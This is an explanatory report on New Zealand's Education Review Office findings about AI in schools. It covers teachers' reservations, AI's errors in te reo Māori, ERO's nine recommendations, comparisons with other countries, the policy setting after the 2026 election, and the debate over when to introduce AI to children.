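About 15 percent of teachers don't use AI in their work. Most of the reasons ERO heard were practical. Teachers said that AI takes too long to use well, that its results are generic or wrong, or that they prefer the control of making their own resources. Some are tired of change. One teacher would rather spend the time understanding the curriculum and matching it to students' needs than "trying to work out how to use an AI tool".

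A small group of teachers refuse to use AI on principle and call themselves conscientious objectors. They worry about what AI does to students' creativity, independence and development, and about the example teachers set. For instance, it is awkward for a teacher to tell a class that writing is worth the effort and then hand out a worksheet written by AI.

Teachers who use AI have a reasonable answer to this. A teacher who has written hundreds of worksheets already has the skill and loses little by having AI write the next one, while a student who has AI write an essay misses the practice the essay was for. This answer is weaker for new teachers, who are still learning to plan. ERO found that teachers use AI at about the same rate, and for the same tasks, however long they have been teaching. New teachers may therefore be giving AI work they still need to practise, and the objectors' worry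 about students could apply to them too.

### Can schools trust AI on te reo Māori and local knowledge?

About half of school leaders (48 percent) and teachers (53 percent) said AI tools were not yet trustworthy or reliable. Secondary teachers were more doubtful than primary teachers (60 percent compared with 45 percent). A primary student complained that a search about butterflies could bring up text about pickles next to a picture of a strawberry. Teachers more often described plausible material that didn't fit the New Zealand curriculum and needed a lot of editing.

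The problem is worse in te reo Māori. Students in Māori-medium units told ERO that AI misspells words or uses them in the wrong context, and one said there was "no way you could fully use AI for Māori". Teachers said it also does badly on New Zealand history, Indigenous knowledge and the perspectives of iwi (Māori tribes). The Ministry gives schools a similar warning about mātauranga (Māori knowledge), te reo, and Pacific languages and cultures. It explains that developers train most AI on material from dominant cultures and languages.

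ERO didn't test any tools on te reo Māori, and it left out the schools that teach mainly in the language, where people would be best able to judge the tools. Its evidence is therefore a set of complaints from early 2026, and newer tools may make fewer spelling mistakes. Mistakes about local history may be harder to fix. Different iwi can remember the same event differently, and much of what they know may never have appeared online, where AI companies could collect it. A chatbot asked about a local battle could give a single account and leave out the version that the students' own families tell.

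Hastings Boys' High School requires its staff and students to review AI's output for cultural accuracy, especially on Māori and Pasifika perspectives. This review depends on the reviewer's own knowledge, so a student who is still learning te reo will miss many of the mistakes, as will a teacher who doesn't speak it.

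## What did the report recommend, and what has been done since?

The Education Review Office (ERO) recommends a national framework for AI in schools, common rules, and more help with tools and training. It does not propose a ban. By 5 December 2026, the main changes were a finished curriculum, which covers online misinformation but is not a national AI framework, and a general election that had yet to produce a government.

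### The nine recommendations

ERO puts its recommendations in three groups. The table matches each one with the survey result that best supports it.

| Recommendation | Survey result behind it |
|---|---|
| **System leadership** | |
| 1. Develop a national framework for AI in education | About three in four schools have no strategic approach |
| **Consistent guidance and expectations** | |
| 2. Set national policy on teachers' use of AI | 28 percent of leaders have a policy on using it for teaching |
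| 3. Set national policy on students' use in schoolwork | Only about a third of leaders have a policy on using it for learning |
| 4. Give guidance on teaching AI literacy across subjects | 31 percent of leaders say their school explicitly teaches students about AI |
| 5. Set consistent rules for assessment | 77 percent of secondary leaders have a policy, but only 22 percent of primary leaders |
| 6. Give parents and whānau consistent guidance | Far fewer parents report AI use than students do |
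| **Tools and support** | |
| 7. Set expectations for choosing and using AI tools | About half of leaders and teachers find AI unreliable |
| 8. Train teachers and leaders | 56 percent of leaders and 45 percent of teachers say they don't know enough to use AI properly |
| 9. Explore whether to provide AI tools centrally | No direct survey result; ERO describes examples from abroad |

ERO doesn't name an agency to carry out any of its nine recommendations, or give a deadline or a cost. The Ministry of Education would presumably write most of the guidance, and NZQA the NCEA rules. A government could accept all nine recommendations and still do very little, especially about central tools, where ERO asks only for a look at "the feasibility".

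Waatea News fairly reads the report as favouring safeguards over attempts to restrict AI altogether, but ERO's proposals leave room for strict limits. ERO wants the policy for students to differ by year level, and one of its two model schools bans AI in Years 1 to 4. A national policy could include the same ban.

### Would a national framework help?

ERO has good evidence that schools handle AI differently, but much less evidence that this does harm. The differences matter most in NCEA, because students from strict and lenient schools earn the same qualification. The harm is less obvious when one Year 6 class may use AI for brainstorming and a class in another city may not. A better argument for a framework is that small schools have no time to write their own rules, and 600 principals would waste effort working out the same privacy advice separately.

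The Education Review Office (ERO) suggests drawing on existing frameworks, and names those of the OECD and UNESCO (the United Nations education agency) and the Scaffolded AI Literacy (SAIL) framework. ERO says such frameworks have different priorities. SAIL treats AI literacy as something everyone needs, at a level that suits their age and purpose. UNESCO prefers a gradual approach in which students understand AI before they use it independently. A guide from Ako Aotearoa, a New Zealand body that supports tertiary teaching, puts teachers' own competence first. New Zealand officials would still have to decide what students of a given age, such as nine-year-olds, may do with a chatbot.

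Teachers' unions abroad are more suspicious of AI frameworks. *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, describes a "dizzying number" of AI frameworks, indexes and indicators. The concern in its title is reasonable, since a framework for using AI well can assume that schools should use it. ERO's first recommendation partly shares this problem, because it calls for a "coherent foundation" for policy and curriculum but not for any test of whether students learn more as a result.

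### How good is the case for common rules?

In the Education Review Office (ERO) survey, secondary schools are furthest ahead on policies for NCEA assessment, where NZQA requires one, which suggests that a requirement gets schools to write policies. Secondary schools are also more likely than primary schools to have set penalties. In ERO's summary edition, 37 percent of primary leaders report no formal consequences for students who misuse AI in schoolwork, compared with 3 percent of secondary leaders.

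It is harder to show that policies change what students do. ERO doesn't compare rates of misuse in schools with and without rules, and fewer than half of the secondary students who know of their school's assessment rules find them useful. National rules would also work only if teachers read them, and nearly three-quarters of teachers had not looked at the Ministry's existing guidance. A longer document on the same website might therefore achieve little. A few worked examples for each year level and subject would probably help teachers more than another statement of principles.

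ERO recommends teaching AI literacy within ordinary subjects. It writes that the benefits for learning "are strongest" when AI is embedded in teaching rather than taught as a separate subject, but its survey did not compare the two approaches. The experiments in Nigeria and Sierra Leone found gains when students used AI in organised sessions, but neither compared these sessions with a separate course about AI. One of the secondary schools ERO praises teaches all its Year 9 students about AI in four dedicated modules, which is closer to the approach ERO advises against.

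There is a good case for giving parents guidance, though ERO's summary of it is a little misleading. ERO reports that three-quarters of parents and whānau want "support" to use AI appropriately for schoolwork. The underlying figures are that 75 percent want their children to learn this and 84 percent want their children to learn how AI works. These parents aren't necessarily asking for guidance themselves. The best reason to provide it is that so many parents don't know their children use AI at all.

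### Tools and training

Leaders and teachers clearly need training, judging by what they say about themselves. The shares who feel they don't know enough are similar in large and small schools, in towns and rural areas, and in rich and poor communities, which is consistent with ERO's conclusion that the gap is "system-wide". But ERO has no evidence on whether training teachers will improve students' thinking.

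Central tools would solve some practical problems. Schools could stop checking the privacy terms of dozens of products, and students whose families can't pay for a good chatbot would have the same one as everyone else. The government could also set the tool to give hints instead of answers. In the Turkish trial, such a tutor avoided the drop in scores caused by an ordinary chatbot but did not raise scores, so a central tool is more likely to prevent harm than to produce a large gain. Students could still use ChatGPT at home to write their essays.

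Slugger O'Toole's opinion piece *AI in NI schools* (2026) reports that Northern Ireland's Education Authority is giving schools Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini, and that its announcement cited one study of Copilot, funded by the supplier. The study recorded what participants believed but did not measure what pupils learned. New Zealand could avoid the same problem by giving a central tool to a randomly chosen half of interested schools a year before the rest, and testing students in both groups without AI.

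### Australia

Australia's education ministers published a national framework for generative AI in October 2023. Its six parts cover teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. According to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, school systems began putting the framework into practice in Term 1 of 2024, and ministers agreed to review it every year. Ministers endorsed the 2024 review in June 2025. Australia's curriculum authority has also worked on how to teach AI concepts from the first year of school to Year 10.

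The Australian Government leaves decisions about particular technologies to the states, territories and non-government school authorities. New South Wales has built NSWEduChat, a free assistant that keeps data in Australia and filters what students can see. The student version is meant to prompt critical thinking instead of giving direct answers. Queensland has its own tool, Corella, which it began introducing to teachers and school leaders in 2026. Students in Years 7 to 12 may use it for studying, researching, summarising and checking their work if their parents consent.

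The Education Review Office gives no results on whether students learn more with either tool. Simply comparing users and non-users wouldn't show whether Corella improves learning, because families who consent may differ from those who don't. Queensland would have to compare similar students or, better, introduce the tool in randomly chosen schools first.

In *What the National AI Plan Means for Schools*, Furze (2025) complained that Australia's framework had still not "been fleshed out". In the Network for Quality Digital Education's *New report calls for urgent action on AI in schools* (2026), Leslie Loble and the cognitive psychologist Jason Lodge urge governments to adopt national standards for AI tools, which were still a draft in March 2026, and to prepare teachers to guide students' use. They think AI can deepen learning, but that students could lose important cognitive abilities without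 national action. So more than two years after Australian schools started using a framework of the kind ERO wants for New Zealand, experts there were asking for much of what ERO recommends besides the framework.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK government set out its plan for generative AI in education in 2025. It offers teachers a four-part training package on understanding AI, interacting with it, using it safely and applying it in schools. The minister Bailey told Parliament in *Schools* (2026) that England's education department also provides guidance, online materials for staff and a toolkit for leaders. Before the plan came out, AI use among those aged 13 to 18 had already risen from 37 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024, according to figures that ERO cites.

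Oak National Academy, which the UK government funds to make teaching resources, built Aila, the lesson planner on trial in 86 primary schools. Teachers rather than students use Aila, so even a good trial result would be weak evidence about students' thinking.

England's school leaders sound much like New Zealand's. In September, MPs on the Commons education committee heard that leaders were struggling to respond to AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Two weeks later, the committee's chair said in Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026) that schools urgently need a framework. Another report that month called for a rapid response unit on AI in the education department. It also recommended that Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, downgrade schools with weak AI strategies, according to Lucas in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (2026). New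 Zealand should be wary of copying the last idea, because it is harder for an inspector to check that a strategy works than that it exists, and schools would have an incentive to produce an impressive document.

Singapore has planned furthest ahead. Its EdTech Masterplan 2030 includes AI in a wider programme of digital skills, teacher training and personalised learning. Students use a national online platform, the Student Learning Space, where an AI assistant gives instant feedback on spelling and punctuation. This should leave teachers more time for harder parts of writing. ERO presents the plan as an example of how to fit AI into a national strategy, but doesn't report a test of its effects. Singapore's high PISA scores aren't evidence that the plan works, because its students did very well long before they had chatbots.

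ERO's examples give a partial view because all these governments are trying to manage AI in schools rather than keep it out. Parshall reports in *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating* that some US school districts are banning AI and some states are limiting classroom technology. ERO could have learned from those places too. Comparing a district that bans AI with a neighbouring one that allows it would be useful if researchers tested students in both before and after the ban.

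### What has happened in New Zealand since July?

The primary teachers' union, NZEI Te Riu Roa, backed a national framework on the day ERO published its report, provided that teachers and their unions help write it. Its president, Ripeka Lessels, warned that inappropriate use of AI could "de-professionalise" teaching, dumb down learning and put children's privacy at risk. She also wanted the discussion to include control of data and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown, and was disappointed that ERO had left out Māori-medium schools. This last criticism is hard to answer, because ERO recommends a framework for the whole country without evidence from the schools where AI's weakness in te reo Māori would do the most damage.

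NZEI also attributed teachers' heavy use of AI to their workload. In a union survey earlier in 2026, 87.5 percent of primary teachers said their workload had risen, and 44.4 percent said the government's curriculum changes had added more than two hours a week. In another, 99 percent of primary principals called the pace of change overwhelming. Unions have an interest in such results, and teachers under pressure may be the most likely to reply. But if the figures are roughly right, teachers who use AI because they are short of time will also struggle to find time for the training ERO proposed.

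The government finished its new curriculum for Years 0 to 10 on 15 September. In the New Zealand Government's *Release of Years 0-10 curriculum marks education milestone* (2026), the education minister, Erica Stanford, said the curriculum would include an explicit focus on online safety for the first time. Students will learn to identify misinformation, privacy risks and extreme content, and learn about effects on mental health. Schools have until the start of 2029 to put the final learning areas fully in place.

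This partly meets ERO's aims for AI literacy, because a student who can spot misinformation on a website is better prepared to spot it in a chatbot's answer. ERO had published its report less than seven weeks earlier, so this is unlikely to be a response to it. Learning about misinformation also does not teach students when to use AI and when to work without it, and even an accurate answer from a chatbot can deprive them of practice. Guidance on AI could address this without further changes to the curriculum, but a child who was in Year 5 when ERO ran its survey will be in Year 8 by 2029.

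During the election campaign, the governing National Party promised on its *Teaching the Basics Brilliantly* page to end screen use in early childhood centres and limit it in primary schools. The promise covers screens in general, so it would also limit AI. It could reduce AI use in primary classrooms more than any of ERO's recommendations, but it would not affect homework, where much of the unnoticed use seems to happen.

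The governing parties, National, Act and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats in the November election, one short of a majority, according to the Associated Press' *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a centrist newcomer* (2026). They need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party new to parliament. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. On 1 December, Chapman wrote in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (2026) that some of the smaller parties' policies directly contradict one another.

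Christopher Luxon remains caretaker prime minister, and by convention a caretaker government avoids major new commitments. Officials can still update guidance, but a national policy for schools would normally wait for new ministers. Schools will probably start the 2027 year, in late January or early February, with mostly the same rules that ERO found inadequate.

### Will the replacement for NCEA deal with AI?

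The government also plans to replace NCEA. Under the proposal it announced in August 2025, students would take a literacy and numeracy award in Year 11 and work towards new certificates in Years 12 and 13. It set aside $74 million in the 2026 Budget to help introduce the new curriculum and qualifications. The Budget came before ERO's report, and its one-line description of the package doesn't mention AI.

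The most important design decision for AI is how much of a student's result comes from supervised exams. NZQA's outright ban on AI covers only external assessment, which recently supplied about a fifth of NCEA credits. If supervised exams made up half of each result, a ban would cover that half without any new rule about AI. Teachers would also spend less time investigating whether students had used AI.

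A three-hour exam is a poor way to assess whether a student can plan an investigation, find sources over several weeks and change their mind. If the new certificates drop projects that require this because students might use AI to do them, students will get less practice at some of the thinking that teachers fear they are losing. Schools could keep these projects by having students do more of the work in class, or by asking each student to defend a finished project in conversation, but both take teachers' time. More exams also mean more marking, which would make the AI marking that NZQA already uses for writing tests more attractive.

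### Should schools teach AI early or wait?

If schools wait until Year 9 or later, when students are about 13, to teach them about AI, children will still use it and will form their habits without the school's help. Most of the primary students in ERO's survey already use AI for schoolwork, and most say they are teaching themselves. In the four primary schools that the New Zealand Council for Educational Research studied in 2024, between 12 and 47 percent of students talked to AI "like a friend", RNZ reported, and about a quarter thought they were better with AI tools than the adults they knew.

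Some young children might also lose useful help. Casap's *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* defends New Mexico's use of Amira, AI software that checks how well children read aloud. The state adopted it in 2025, having been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students. *Bans aren’t the answer* (2026), from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, compares being "for or against AI" to being for or against electricity in 1889, and argues for managing risks and benefits together. Both are good arguments against a blanket ban, but weaker ones for giving a nine-year-old a chatbot, since a child using software that listens to them read still does the reading.

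People who would rather wait argue that to judge an AI answer, students need to know something about the subject and how to put an argument together, and that they learn this mostly by reading, writing and making mistakes. In Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exams regulator, calls "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. He points to the harm he believes unlimited access to smartphones has done to young people.

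Tom Richmond, a former adviser to England's education department, fears a "cognitive collapse", in which standards fall because pupils and teachers no longer think as hard about their work. Tes reports that his paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, criticises government guidance for paying "too little attention" to AI's effect on learning. The criticism is fair, and much of it also applies to ERO's recommendations. Some of his evidence is weaker, such as a study of 666 people in which frequent AI users did worse at critical thinking. As with PISA, people who find such thinking hard may use AI more.

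The best argument for delay is that a late start with chatbots is much easier to fix than reaching 13 without being able to write a paragraph. A student who first uses a chatbot at 13 can learn the basics in a few weeks, and the tools they might have learned at nine will have changed by then. But habits such as checking a claim before believing it take years to form, so a school can't leave all of AI literacy until later.

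Lodge and Loble suggest letting students hand lower-order tasks to AI while they build critical thinking and the ability to manage their own learning. This makes sense for a 16-year-old who can already spell and has an essay to plan. But a seven-year-old is still learning to spell, and even Singapore's automatic corrections could replace useful practice if the child just accepts them. What counts as lower-order depends on what the student can already do, so a national policy that lists permitted tasks without regard to age would be a mistake.

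Both sides can agree on teaching young children about AI. A teacher can show a Year 5 class a chatbot's confident wrong answer, ask them to find the mistake, and explain why the chatbot made it, without any child having an account. The Day of AI, a New Zealand programme that ERO describes, takes roughly this approach, with short, structured lessons on how AI works and where it fails. The two sides disagree over whether young children should also use AI for their own writing and problem solving. No trial has followed early and late starters for long enough to settle this. Until one does, it seems wiser for children to wait before using AI for any skill they are still learning, though lessons about AI can start well before then.
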